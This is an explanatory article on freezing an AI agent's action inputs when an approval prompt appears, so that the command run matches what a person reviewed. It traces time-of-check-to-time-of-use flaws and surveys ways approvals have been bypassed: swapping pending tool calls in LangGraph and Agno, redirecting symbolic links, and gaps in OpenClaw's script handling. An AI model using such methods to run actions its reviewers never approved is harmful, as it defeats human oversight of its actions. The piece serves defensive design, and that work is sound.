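# Freezing an AI agent's action inputs at approval so that what runs is what was reviewed

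## How an approved action can change before it runs

Freezing an AI agent's action inputs means that, when a person first sees the approval request, the system copies everything the proposed action depends on, and later runs the action from that copy instead of from the live files. People often approve an action some time before it runs, and the files, settings and programs behind it can change in between. Without the copy, the computer can then do something the person didn't approve, even though the wording of the request hasn't changed.

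### Agents, tool calls and approval prompts

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as shell commands, and other software carries them out. The model only produces text, so developers give it descriptions of tools, such as a file editor, a web browser or a database. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names one tool and the values to pass to it. A separate program called the harness reads the call, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next call. One session can run to hundreds of these rounds, on the user's machine and with the user's privileges, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026).

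Most harnesses include a shell tool, which passes a line of text to the operating system's command interpreter and lets an agent start almost any program on the machine. When an agent edits a file with a built-in tool, the harness makes the edit itself, so it can identify the file being changed. A shell command instead runs programs outside the harness, which has only the text of the command to go on.

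The harness can pause before carrying out a tool call and ask a person to approve it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports this kind of approval in 15 of 21 production systems. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires approval by default for shell commands and file edits, but not for reading or searching files.

Anthropic's documentation for developers who build their own applications on the same software describes what happens during the pause. The harness passes the tool's name and input to a function the developer has written. The application shows these to the user and waits, with no time limit. If the user approves, the tool runs with the input the model requested, unless the application returns an altered one. If the program cannot reasonably keep running until the user answers, it can exit and resume from a saved session when the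 answer comes.

The approval prompt for a shell command usually shows the command but not the contents of the files it names, because the tool's input is only the command line. To add those contents, the harness would have to work out which files the command is going to read. The command's text is a poor guide to that because, as Zhong and colleagues point out, the same program can have different effects depending on its arguments and environment. They collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found uninformative approval prompts among the causes in 31. One of their examples is a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

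Many people do not look closely at these prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes one participant who clicks through repeated requests without reading them closely, and cites a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of prompts. But 22.4% of the practitioners surveyed refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time. A change after the prompt appears does the most harm to careful reviewers like these, since people who approve without reading have no review to invalidate. If a reviewer has opened the script and checked the settings, a later edit can undo that work without any sign on the screen.

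### The deploy.sh example

One example serves for the whole subject. An agent is working in a project directory of 40,000 files that together take up 4 GiB (a GiB is about 1.07 billion bytes). It has finished a fix and requests the shell command `sh ./deploy.sh`, which tells the interpreter `sh` to carry out the instructions in the file `deploy.sh`. The file holds four lines:

```
. ./lib.sh
target=$(read_setting config.json upload_target)
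python3 build.py release/
upload release/ "$target"
```

The first line loads `lib.sh`, a file of shared functions. The second reads an address from the settings file `config.json`. The third runs `build.py` in Python, which writes the finished product into the directory `release/`. The last line uploads that directory to the address. The prompt shows only the fourteen-character command that runs the script. Even someone who reads every line of `deploy.sh` does not yet know what the upload does, because `read_setting` and `upload` are defined in `lib.sh`.

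Suppose the prompt appears at 14:00, when `config.json` holds the address of a test server. The reviewer opens the file at 14:02, sees the test server, and is called away. At 14:08 a colleague changes the address to the public server for an unrelated reason. The reviewer approves the action at 14:20. The shell then starts, reads the new address, and sends the half-tested build to the public server.

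The approval gap is the time between when a person sees an action and when the action reads its inputs, so it continues after the person clicks to approve. Each input has its own gap because a program opens its files as it needs them. The gap for `config.json` is a little over twenty minutes. If `build.py` loads a module three minutes into its run, the gap for that module is about twenty-three minutes.

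The action inputs are everything that can alter what an action does: the command, its arguments, the working directory, environment variables, files, programs, network replies and the clock. Only the command and its arguments are certain to be in the prompt. In the example, the working directory determines which `deploy.sh` the `./` refers to. The environment variable `PATH` lists where the shell looks for programs, so it determines which `python3` runs. If `build.py` downloads a component, the server's reply is an input. If `build.py` puts the date in a version number, the clock is an input too.

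### Who changes an input while the request waits

The files an action depends on can still change while the agent waits for approval. The agent may have already started a background job that keeps writing to them, such as a program that rebuilds files whenever a source changes. In some systems the requester could rewrite the script after approval, as GitLab's *OpenClaw's system.run approvals did not bind mutable script operands* (2026) records for the agent program OpenClaw. Another agent may be working on a different task in the same directory. A colleague may save a file on a shared drive, or the reviewer may save one in another window and forget about it. An automatic update can replace `python3` or one of its libraries, which are easy to overlook because they lie outside the project.

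An attacker can also change an approved action, and needs write access to only one of its inputs, even an inconspicuous one such as a helper function in `lib.sh` or a package that `build.py` loads. The attacker benefits from waiting for the approval prompt before changing the input, because whatever the reviewer inspects at that point is still clean.

Innocent changes need as much attention as hostile ones. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, describe an insurance agent that can settle claims of less than $5,000 on its own but needs a senior person's approval for anything larger. The agent approves a claim for $4,800. Before the money goes out, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200, above the agent's limit. The approval is now out of date, even though everyone has behaved properly. The researchers replayed 42 scripted cases through a system designed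 to detect such changes, which found 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. It held back the action in time in 14 of these cases. In the other, the action had already taken effect and the system had to compensate for it. Because the researchers wrote the cases themselves, the results don't measure how often this happens in practice.

Agents that operate web browsers face the same problem. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that a web page's own scripts, timers and network replies change it independently of the agent. The page the agent acts on can therefore differ from the page it looked at, even if no one intended the change.

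If an attacker had made the same edit to `config.json` that the colleague made at 14:08, the file would contain the same bytes. A defence that relies on detecting malice would allow the colleague's edit, and the build would still reach the public server.

### Time of check to time of use

Computer scientists call this kind of fault time of check to time of use, or TOCTOU. A program checks something, the thing changes, and the program then uses it as if it had not changed. *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification* (Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, 2008) traces the description to McPhee, who wrote in 1974 about operating systems that run several tasks at once.

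A 1976 report from the US National Bureau of Standards uses the name and gives an example in three steps. A user's program first asks the operating system to read a record from a file into the program's own memory. The operating system checks that the memory address belongs to the program, then queues the request because the device is busy. While the request waits, the program replaces the address with one inside the operating system. When the device is free, the operating system uses the new address and copies the record over its own instructions. Because the user supplied the record's contents, the user has now rewritten part of the operating system. The `config.json` case is nearly the same, except that the wait is for a busy reviewer instead of a busy device.

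*Protection Errors in Operating Systems* (Carlstedt, 1978) lists a similar error, in which a privileged procedure received its parameters by reference, as the memory location of the values. A user could arrange for the values to change after the procedure had validated them. The paper mentions that passing parameters only by value, as copies, would have prevented this. A file name in a shell command is a parameter passed by reference. Freezing the inputs of `sh ./deploy.sh` amounts to passing them by value, but there may be thousands of inputs and the command names only one.

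Later work studied files. Wei and Pu (2005), in *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems*, give the example of a mail server that checks that a user's mailbox is an ordinary file and then appends new messages to it with administrator rights. Between the two steps, the user replaces the mailbox with a link to the system's password file. The server then writes the message into the password file, and a well-chosen message gives the user control of the machine. They counted 224 pairs of Linux file operations open to this sort of interference.

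They also considered such attacks hard to carry out, because the attacker has only milliseconds to act. Carlstedt had thought accidents rare for much the same reason, because two processes must reach the same data within a very small interval. But attackers found a way to slow the victim program down. Tsafrir and colleagues describe the "filesystem maze", a file name so elaborate that the program takes a long time to follow it, which lets the attacker win the race almost every time. An attacker doesn't need this trick when an action is waiting for approval, because the time the person takes to respond already provides the delay.

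Even before a human is involved, agents have longer gaps than conventional programs. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured an average of 1.70 seconds between one tool call and the next call that relied on it. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) reports a mean of 6.51 seconds, over ten tasks, between the screenshot and the action for an agent that operates a desktop by looking at screenshots. The twenty minutes in the example is about 180 times the desktop agent's gap and about a million times a one-millisecond window.

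When the gap between approval and execution lasts many minutes, accidental changes are no longer rare. If edits to a file arrive at random at an average rate of λ per minute, the chance of at least one edit during a gap of t minutes is 1 − e^(−λt). If someone edits `config.json` on average once in an eight-hour day, λ is 1/480, and the chance of an edit is about 4% during a twenty-minute gap and about one in 29 million during a one-millisecond gap. If all the files that the action reads receive a total of thirty edits a day, the chance for a twenty-minute gap rises to about 71%. Real edits come in bursts, particularly when other agents are working, so these figures only indicate the rough scale.

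Some approvals do not expire. Claude Code offers a "don't ask again" answer, which Anthropic describes as permanent for a given shell command in a given project directory. A user who gives that answer for `sh ./deploy.sh` also approves every later version of the script. Freezing the inputs does not help here, because a standing permission is meant to let the current version run without review.

The check itself also differs from the 1970s case. An operating system checks something narrow, such as whether an address lies in a permitted range, and can easily check it again. A reviewer judges whether an upload is a good idea at this point in the project. Software cannot repeat that judgement at the moment of use without going back to the reviewer, who may take another twenty minutes, but it can establish on its own whether the material is still the same.

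Agent researchers have given this problem little attention so far. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) sorts 39 papers by the main mechanism they address and finds two on time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaws. It also cites a similar flaw in Claude Code, since fixed. Versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user accepted the dialog asking whether to trust it.

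### Sameness and safety

Freezing aims to ensure that the action reads the same bytes the approval prompt was based on. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) has a similar aim for browser payments, "what you approve is what executes", and records the recipient and amount at approval to compare them with the request that leaves the browser. A payment has only a few values that matter, but `deploy.sh` has no such short list because any byte of `lib.sh` might matter.

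Freezing the inputs guarantees that they stay the same, but it doesn't show that the action is safe. If `lib.sh` already contained a function at 14:00 that sends passwords to a stranger, the frozen copy contains it too and will run it at 14:20. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a build command whose prompt looks harmless while a malicious package in the project reads the user's private login key. Freezing that project would preserve the malicious package. Freezing also preserves mistakes. If the colleague's edit at 14:08 had corrected a wrong address, the frozen run would still use the wrong one.

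The guarantee also depends on which version of a file the reviewer sees. Suppose the system captures the inputs at 14:00 and the reviewer first opens `config.json` at 14:15 in an ordinary editor. The editor shows the live file, which now points to the public server, but the action will use the frozen copy, which points to the test server. The reviewer has again approved something other than what runs. A system that freezes inputs therefore has to open the frozen copy when the reviewer asks to see a file.

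## Checking again, locking the original, or running a copy

An approval request has four moments, labelled t0 to t3. The approval gap runs from t1 to t3.

| Moment | What happens | In the `deploy.sh` example |
|---|---|---|
| t0 | The agent proposes the action | Just before 14:00 |
| t1 | The harness shows the request to a person | 14:00 |
| t2 | The person decides | 14:20 |
| t3 | The action runs and reads its inputs | From 14:20 until the script ends |

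Copying the inputs at t2 is too late to preserve what the reviewer read, although it would let the system skip the copy for every request the person refuses. The reviewer read `config.json` at 14:02 and the colleague changed it at 14:08, so a copy made at 14:20 contains the address of the public server. The system would protect that unreviewed version from any further change and then run it.

Copying the inputs just after the prompt appears still leaves a smaller opening, because an attacker watching for the prompt can change a file before it is copied. The sound order is to copy the inputs before t1, build the prompt from that copy, ask the person, and run the action from the same copy. The reviewer and the program then read the same bytes, even if the live file changes.

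Generating the approval prompt from the stored request also avoids relying on the agent's own account of what it is about to do. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) compared the two kinds of prompt, using 15 language models in place of the human reviewer. The models refused 30% of harmful requests when given only the agent's description, and 98% when ordinary software generated the prompt from the stored request. In one case, the agent's description of an email sending a report to the user's boss left out a blind copy to an outside address. All 15 models approved the description, and all 15 refused the generated prompt. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests when given generated prompts, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. No people took part, so the test doesn't show how often a human reviewer would notice a harmful request.

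An approval prompt can mislead even if nothing changes after t1. *Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) describes a release of OpenClaw whose prompt for certain shell commands showed only part of the command, leaving out arguments that determined what ran. In all three of Kumar's trials, approving the visible part let the hidden command run. The next release checked the full list of arguments and rejected the mismatch.

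### Comparing the inputs again at t3

One response to a change is to detect it and refuse to run the action. The system can detect changes with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. The common SHA-256 method produces a 32-byte hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. The harness hashes every input when it prepares the prompt, stores the results, and hashes the inputs again at t3. If all the hashes match, it runs the action. Otherwise, it refuses and asks for a new approval.

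In the example, the hash of `config.json` no longer matches at 14:20, so the upload doesn't happen. The method also needs little storage. Hashes for all 40,000 project files take up about 1.3 million bytes, compared with 4 GiB for the files themselves.

The disadvantage is that the hash changes whether someone corrects a spelling mistake in a comment or changes the upload address. If the files that the action reads receive thirty edits a day at random times, as in the earlier estimate, the chance of no edit during a twenty-minute wait is about 29%. The reviewer would have to approve the action about three and a half times on average, for a total of seventy minutes of waiting. Someone who keeps seeing the same request because of trivial edits may well stop reading it.

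Comparing hashes also leaves a gap in which someone can change the file after the check. The harness hashes `deploy.sh` and then starts `sh`, which opens the file again by name. The gap may last only milliseconds for `deploy.sh`, but it lasts three minutes for a module that `build.py` loads three minutes into its run.

More comparisons by name cannot close this gap against a capable attacker. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, proved this for a well-known fault in Unix programs that run with an administrator's rights on behalf of an ordinary user. Such a program first asks the operating system whether the user may read a file, using a call named `access`, and then opens the file with a call named `open`. An attacker can replace the file between the two calls. The proof shows that no sequence of calls is secure under these assumptions:

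- The program can find out what the user may read only from the file's name, and not from a file it has already opened.
- No single call both checks the permission and hands over the file.
- The attacker can win every race against the program.

In the proof, a program makes *n* permission checks, mixed in any order with other calls. The attacker makes the filename point to a permitted file just before each check and to a forbidden one just after, so every check examines the permitted file and every other call reaches the forbidden one. The program gets consistent results and can't detect the switch, however large *n* is. Dean and Hu concluded that no portable, deterministic solution exists without a change to the operating system's interface. They excluded methods that switch between user identities because these behave differently across Unix systems.

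They added that the argument also applies to any check and use that a program cannot combine into one step. Hashing a file by name and then letting `sh` open it by name is one example.

Dean and Hu also offered a probabilistic workaround, in which the program repeats the check and the opening *k* more times and requires the same file every time. An attacker then has to win 2*k* + 1 races in a row. If the chance of winning one race is *p*, the chance of winning them all is about *p*^(2*k*+1). When *p* is one in ten and *k* is 7, the chance is about one in a million billion.

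A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) broke the workaround with very high probability in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, a reply that reused the original paper's title. They used the filesystem maze, which makes the program wait for the disk at each step. Tsafrir and colleagues explain that the attacker also tracks which step the program has reached by watching when the system last read certain links. This brings *p* close to one, so repeating the check no longer helps. Hu conceded that the scheme had been "beautifully and thoroughly demolished".

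Three years later, *Portably Preventing File Race Attacks with User-Mode Path Resolution* (Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, 2008) gave a deterministic solution that needs no change to the operating system. The program follows the path itself, one directory at a time. At each step it looks up the next part of the path, opens it, and confirms that it opened the same object it had looked up. It then works out the user's permission from the opened object. An attacker who makes a name lead to a different file cannot redirect a file that is already open. The 2004 theorem still holds, but it doesn't apply to this method because it assumes that a program can judge permission only by name.

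For an approval system, this suggests that the harness should open each file first and then check the opened file. That fixes which file the harness is using, but not what the file contains. If the colleague's editor saves `config.json` in place, the bytes change after the harness has opened and checked the file. To prevent that as well, the harness has to read the bytes into memory that it alone controls, hash them there, and give those same bytes to the program, which means it is running a copy.

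Developers can also shorten the gap without closing it. Lilienthal and Hong did this for the delay between one tool call and the next, when no person is involved. They used GPT-4o to label every ordered pair of tools in which the second relies on something the first reads. Their software then merged each such pair into one tool that does both steps without going back to the model in between. In a simulated Slack workspace, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

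The merged tools help only where the labels identify the risk. The researchers judged 56 of the benchmark's 66 tasks to be vulnerable. The automatic labels identified 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. When the researchers combined merging with monitoring and reworded instructions, the share of completed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%.

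A developer could merge the final comparison with the start of the action in the same way, but no tool can merge in the person's review, which has to finish before the action starts.

### Locking the original

A system can also prevent any change to the inputs from t1 until the action finishes. Operating systems provide several ways to do this, but none suits a long wait.

Ordinary file locks on Linux are advisory, so they restrain only programs that check for the lock before writing, and most text editors don't. An administrator can instead set the immutable flag on a file, which is stronger because it prevents anyone from writing to the file, renaming it or deleting it. An administrator can also mount a directory tree as read-only, but the same files may remain writable through another path. Linux can't switch an entire filesystem to read-only while any program has a file on it open for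 writing, as a background build often does.

Suppose the lock works. At 14:08 the colleague tries to save `config.json` and gets an error. The background build stops because it cannot write its output. Another agent in the same directory fails too, and may waste time trying to repair the permissions. If the reviewer goes home without answering, the project stays locked until morning. The system could let the lock expire, but the pending request would then lose its protection. An agent that makes three requests an hour, each with a twenty-minute wait, would keep the project locked all day without any ill intent, and a malicious agent could lock everyone else out just by asking for approval.

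Similar disruption was acceptable in earlier research because it was brief. Tsafrir and colleagues describe a modified operating system by Tsyrklevich and Yee that suspends any process interfering with a check and the use that follows it. If the system suspends the wrong process, that process is only paused temporarily. This is tolerable when the check and the use are milliseconds apart, but a colleague whose editor hangs for twenty minutes will probably close it and lose work.

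Locking works better for something nobody else needs to edit, such as the stored tool call itself. Kumar tested this with LangGraph, a framework for building agents, by letting one user edit a pending request and another approve it. The approver saw a transfer of 20 units to a known vendor. Before the approver responded, the first user replaced it with a transfer of 2,000 units to another account, and the approval released the larger transfer. Kumar lists 12 releases of the LangGraph server as affected, and the swap worked in all of them. When Kumar added an access rule that stopped the first user from editing the pending request, the original transfer went through unchanged. The rule protects only that record, so it doesn't get in the way of anyone editing the project's files.

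### Running a copy that nobody else can write

The system can run the action from its own copy instead of watching or locking the original, so later changes don't affect what runs. The colleague can still save `config.json` at 14:08 and the build can continue, but the upload at 14:20 goes to the test server.

Operating system developers faced a similar choice with security tools called system-call wrappers. A program makes a system call to have the kernel, the core of the operating system, do something such as open a file or connect to a network. A wrapper intercepts the call and checks its arguments before the kernel acts on them. Small values, such as process numbers, are passed in the call itself, so the wrapper and the kernel use the same ones. Longer values, such as file names and network addresses, stay in the program's memory, and the call contains only their location. The wrapper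 copies these values from memory to check them, and the kernel later copies them again to use them.

Watson's attacks in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* take place between those two copies. One target was Sysjail, which confines programs to an assigned network address. The attacking program asks for the permitted address, which Sysjail copies and approves. A second process on another processor then overwrites the address in memory that the two processes share. The kernel copies the new address and uses it, so the program escapes its confinement.

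In one of the toolkits that Watson attacked, the interval was often between 5,000 and 15,000 processor cycles, which is under five microseconds on the machine used. The attacks still succeeded every time. On a machine with only one processor, Watson arranged for part of the arguments to be on disk, so that the kernel had to pause for several million cycles to fetch it. Of the 23 wrappers supplied with that toolkit for Unix systems, 16 had at least one such flaw. Watson also altered commands as a monitoring tool was recording them, so that the log did not match what had run. An approval log could be wrong in the same way if the harness records the live files at a different time than the action reads them.

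One remedy is to read each argument only once. Watson describes a system called SLIC that copies each argument into a kernel buffer the first time anything reads it. Every later read, by the wrapper or the kernel, comes from that buffer. The program can still change its own memory, but this no longer affects the call. This is significantly slower because the system has to copy every such argument. Other designs pass all the arguments to the kernel together, or move the security check into the kernel, where it can briefly lock the object it is checking.

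A copy only helps if it is kept where the agent can't change it. Another tool, Systrace, placed its copies in a reserved part of the calling program's own memory. Other threads of that program could still write there, and Watson found that on OpenBSD an attacker could replace the reserved part with memory shared with another process. A frozen copy of `deploy.sh` in a temporary directory would have the same weakness if the agent, or a job it had started, could write to that directory.

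A developer named Dawidek tried locking a call's arguments by marking the memory that held them as read-only until the call finished. But hardware protects memory in whole pages of several thousand bytes, so the lock also blocked writes to any unrelated data that other threads may have kept in the same page. Those threads then failed with unexpected errors. SLIC's buffers avoid this because they leave the program's own memory writable.

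Watson distinguishes attacks that change an argument from attacks that change what the argument means. Reading the argument once into a buffer stops only attacks that change the argument. If the argument is a file name, the system can preserve every character of it and still open a different file, because someone has since put another file under that name.

### Freezing only the call

The simplest way to freeze an approved action is to store the tool call when the agent makes it, and later execute the stored call. Kodathala and colleagues built a system that works this way, called ASU (for Agent Step-Up), and described it in October 2026. It relies on a gateway, a separate program on a machine that the agent cannot control, and works as follows:

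1. The agent sends its tool call to the gateway.
2. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form that lists the tool, the arguments and their types, the recipients or other targets, the user, and an expiry time. It stores this record and computes its hash.
3. The gateway gives the agent an identifier for the request and nothing else.
4. The user opens an approval page on a phone. The gateway generates the page from the stored record and puts any explanation from the agent in a box marked as untrusted.
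5. If the user approves, the phone signs a message that includes the hash, using a passkey, which is a login key that stays on the phone.
6. The agent sends the identifier again. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored call. If the agent also sends arguments and they differ from the stored ones, the gateway returns an error and runs nothing.

The gateway stores the call before anyone sees the prompt, which is the sound order. The delay is small. On a laptop, the gateway took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to accept a call that needs approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the user's signature. These times exclude network delay and the time the person takes to decide.

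Many existing frameworks don't do even this much. Kodathala and colleagues tested ten agent runtimes, the software that runs agents, by trying to change a call after its approval. Of the eight approval mechanisms for which they could measure the result, three executed only what the user had approved, one resisted only some changes, and four allowed a substitution.

| Result | Runtime | What happens after approval |
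|---|---|---|
| Bound | OpenAI Agents SDK | Rejects a resumed run if the arguments differ |
| Bound | AutoGen (code approval) | Runs exactly the code the user approved |
| Bound | MCP Python SDK | Keeps the arguments on the server |
| Partly bound | Google ADK | Rejects mismatched confirmations, but anyone who can write to its session store can change the arguments |
| Not bound | LangGraph | Runs whatever arguments are in the saved state |
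| Not bound | Agno | Runs whatever arguments are in the saved state |
| Not bound | Pydantic AI | Runs the arguments in a message history that the caller supplies |
| Not bound | CrewAI (tool-call hook) | Lets a later piece of code alter arguments that an earlier one approved |

These results cover the approval features as the frameworks supply them, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps. Kumar had already found the fault in Agno: after an administrator approved a transfer of 20 units, seven tested releases transferred 2,000. The later audit repeated that test on a newer release, 3.1.3, and the substitution still worked. Both Kumar and the audit found that OpenAI's kit rejected altered calls.

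Kodathala and colleagues also tested symbolic links, which are filesystem entries that redirect to another file. In their scripted trials, a simulated user approved an action on a path containing a link, and the attacker then pointed the link at a different file. The attack worked in every trial when the approval covered a whole session rather than a particular call, and in none against ASU. When the tool runs on the gateway's own machine, ASU follows any links as it builds the record and stores the path they lead to, so changing a link afterwards has no effect.

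But freezing the call does not freeze the files it names. For `sh ./deploy.sh`, a gateway of this kind would store the command and perhaps the script's full path. At 14:20 it would run exactly the command the reviewer approved, with a matching hash and a valid signature, but the script would then read the live `config.json` and send the build to the public server. ASU's designers used an automated prover to show that, under stated assumptions, the gateway executes only calls the user approved. The proof would still be correct here, because the contents of `config.json` are not part of the call.

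This matters less for a payment, because the few values that count are all in the call. An email's contents are mostly in the call too, unless it has an attachment that the call identifies by its path.

### The case for comparison

Kumar argues that, just before an action takes effect, the system should work out in full what it is about to do and compare that with what the person approved. If the two differ in any way that matters, it refuses or asks again. It also checks that the approval has not expired or already been used, and applies the current policy to the action. Kumar calls this check "the portable invariant" and treats preventing changes to a pending request as an additional safeguard.

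This preference makes sense because access rules that block changes have to suit each product, and they fail when a legitimate retry or update needs to alter the request. A comparison works whatever caused the change. It also lets the reviewer learn of new information. If the colleague's edit at 14:08 had corrected a wrong address, a comparison would have stopped the upload for another review, while a frozen copy would have sent the build to the wrong place. A system can also compare things it cannot copy, such as a bank account balance.

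Kumar's evidence, however, comes from tool calls and command lines, which are small enough to hold in memory. Software can check such a record against the approved version and then execute the record it checked, with no gap in between. It can also identify which differences matter, because the amount and the recipient are in separate fields. With `deploy.sh`, the comparison would have to cover every file the script will read, and it could not distinguish a corrected comment from a new address. The script would then open the files again by name, and the 2004 proof applies to that step.

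Kumar ranks comparison above a safeguard that stops people from changing the pending request, which is also a form of locking. A private copy, by contrast, leaves them free to change the original. Kumar did not weigh comparison against running from a copy of the files, so the ranking doesn't show which of those two is better.

Running a copy is the stronger option when an action reads many files after a long wait, because only a copy guarantees that the program reads what the reviewer could see. The system can still compare the copy with the live files at t3 and tell the reviewer that `config.json` has changed, while keeping the frozen version ready to run. Comparison alone may be enough for a short wait and a few inputs, provided the program uses the same bytes that the system checked.

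Both methods protect only the files that the system has identified. `deploy.sh` names `lib.sh`, `config.json` and `build.py`, but not the modules that `build.py` loads.

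## Finding every input an action will read

An action's input closure is the complete set of inputs it reads, including whatever the programs it starts read. A system can freeze only the inputs it has listed, and the action reads the others as they are when it runs. If the list for `sh ./deploy.sh` leaves out `config.json`, the colleague's edit at 14:08 still sends the build to the public server, even if the system freezes every other input.

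An incomplete list of inputs still helps against accidental changes. If the system freezes the files that receive twenty-seven of the thirty daily edits in the earlier estimate, the chance that an unfrozen file changes during a twenty-minute gap falls from 71% to about 12%. The list helps much less against an attacker, who can choose an input that is not on it.

### The closure of deploy.sh

One way to define the closure is to build it in rounds. Let C₀ be the command, its arguments, the working directory and the environment variables. Let R(C) be everything that programs read when they run with the inputs in C. Each round adds what the previous one uncovered:

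Cₖ₊₁ = Cₖ ∪ R(Cₖ)

The closure is complete when a round adds nothing new. Suppose the `upload` function in `lib.sh` calls `curl`, a program for transferring files. The inputs to `deploy.sh` then fall into six layers.

| Layer | Inputs | Where their names appear |
|---|---|---|
| Command and surroundings | `sh`, `./deploy.sh`, the working directory, `PATH` and other environment variables | The prompt shows the command, and the harness can record the rest |
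| Script | The text of `deploy.sh` | In the command |
| Files the script uses | `lib.sh`, `config.json`, `build.py`, anything already in `release/` | In the script |
| Programs and libraries | `sh`, `python3`, `curl`, the system's shared libraries, Python's modules | Partly in the script, partly inside the programs |
| Files found by convention | Start-up files, settings in the home directory, security certificates | In the programs' manuals |
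| Outside replies | Downloads, address lookups, the clock, random numbers | Nowhere until the action runs |

The directory `release/` is an input because the last line of the script uploads everything in it. The system doesn't need to capture the files that `build.py` writes there, since the action creates them. But if an old file of test passwords is already in the directory, the script uploads that too.

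Files that programs load by convention are easy to miss because their names don't appear in the command or the script. When `curl` starts, it looks for `.curlrc` in the user's home directory, and one line in that file can route every upload through another machine. Python imports `sitecustomize` at start-up if it finds one. Git runs programs called hooks at set points, such as just before it creates a commit.

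The absence of a file can also be an input. To find `python3`, the shell tries each directory in `PATH` in order. If the first is the user's own `bin` directory and has no `python3`, the shell goes on to the system's copy. Anyone who adds a file of that name to the first directory changes what runs without touching any existing file. Python searches for modules in a similar way, starting with the script's directory, so a new file called `json.py` next to `build.py` would override Python's standard `json` module. Hashing the existing files again would not reveal either change. The system has to record where each search failed, or capture whole directories so that the frozen version lacks the new file.

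The contents of one input can determine which others the action reads. If `build.py` loads whichever plug-in `config.json` names, an edit to `config.json` can change which files are in the closure. No tool can work out the closure of every program from the program's text alone. For example, a script could run a long calculation and open one more file only if the calculation finishes. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary calculation will finish, a result that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936. A system therefore has to accept missing some inputs, collect more than the action needs, or refuse some actions.

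The approval system can list an action's inputs by parsing the command, tracing a trial run in a sandbox, or copying a whole area of the disk. The table shows what each method captures for `deploy.sh` if the sandbox has no network connection.

| Input | Parse the command | Trace a trial run | Copy the project | Copy the whole disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `deploy.sh` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `lib.sh`, `config.json`, `build.py` | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
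| `python3` and its libraries | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| `.curlrc` in the home directory | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A project module that `build.py` loads only after a successful download | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A server's reply | No | No | No | No |
| Files the action never reads | Almost none | Few | Most of the 40,000 | Nearly everything on the machine |

### Parsing the command

The harness can pick out the file names in a command and add those files to the list. This takes almost no time and doesn't run anything. For `sh ./deploy.sh`, it finds one file, `deploy.sh`.

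The harness could parse the script as well, and would find `lib.sh`, `config.json` and `build.py` named in it. But it would need a separate parser for each language, such as shell or Python, and each parser would fail when a program computes a file name. Parsing can also collect files the action never reads, though rarely many. For example, `echo deploy.sh` prints the file's name without opening the file.

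OpenClaw's developers have been extending a parser of this kind throughout 2026. Numbered public security advisories describe their fixes, most of which concern commands that OpenClaw runs on a connected machine, called a node.

Release 2026.2.26 tied each approval to the command's arguments, the working directory, the agent's session and a hash of the environment variables. Before that, someone could in some setups reuse an approved request with different environment variables (OSV, *GHSA-hjvp-qhm6-wrh2*, 2026). Release 2026.3.1 added the program's identity. Until then, approving a bare name such as `tr` did not fix which program would run, so a change in the `PATH` search could start a different one (GitLab, *GHSA-q399-23r3-hfx4*, 2026).

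Approvals did not cover the text of scripts until 7 March, when the developers added shell scripts and scripts for a few other interpreters. A day later, their own review found that they had missed `bun` and `deno`, two programs that run JavaScript. GitLab dates the fix for those to 9 March.

OSV's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's fixed set of recognised interpreters also omitted `tsx` and `jiti`, which run TypeScript programs. For commands that used them, OpenClaw recorded no script file and skipped the check before execution. GCVE's *GHSA-XF99-J42Q-5W5P* (2026) describes a related flaw, in which OpenClaw accepted approvals for some commands even though it could not identify one specific script file to protect. Since release 2026.3.11, OpenClaw will not run an approved interpreter command unless it can identify exactly one local file.

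Even this rule left gaps. OSV's *GHSA-w6wx-jq6j-6mcj* (2026) reports that until release 2026.4.2, someone could replace an approved local script that ran through `pnpm dlx`, a package-running command, although OpenClaw already covered the closely related `pnpm exec`. Release 2026.4.12 fixed a gap with `busybox` and `toybox`, which each pack many small tools into one program file. They could obscure which tool would run, according to Mondoo's *GHSA-2cq5-mf3v-mx44*, so OpenClaw now refuses them when it cannot safely tie the approval to a file.

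These later gaps suggest that the refusal rule still depended on a list, because the software first had to recognise a command as one that runs scripts. Nobody can complete such a list, since anyone can publish a new script runner. A missing entry in a list of dangerous commands lets unreviewed code run, while a missing entry in a list of harmless commands only causes an unnecessary prompt or refusal. OpenClaw also has a list of harmless commands. Its *Exec approvals — advanced* names six text tools, including `cut` and `wc`, that can run without further permission. They may only process text that another program passes to them, and OpenClaw rejects any file name or unfamiliar option.

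As of early December 2026, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes the protection of script files as best-effort and "not a complete model of every interpreter/runtime loader path". On the gateway, OpenClaw's central machine, the software now records every program that the command line itself starts and checks each one again before launch. It refuses the command if a new program has appeared earlier in `PATH`. A version of the page from May 2026, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals advanced*, does not mention this check. On a remote node, the check of programs inside a shell command begins only after the approved command arrives, so it does not detect a program substituted while the command awaited approval. The files that a login shell reads at start-up are also unprotected.

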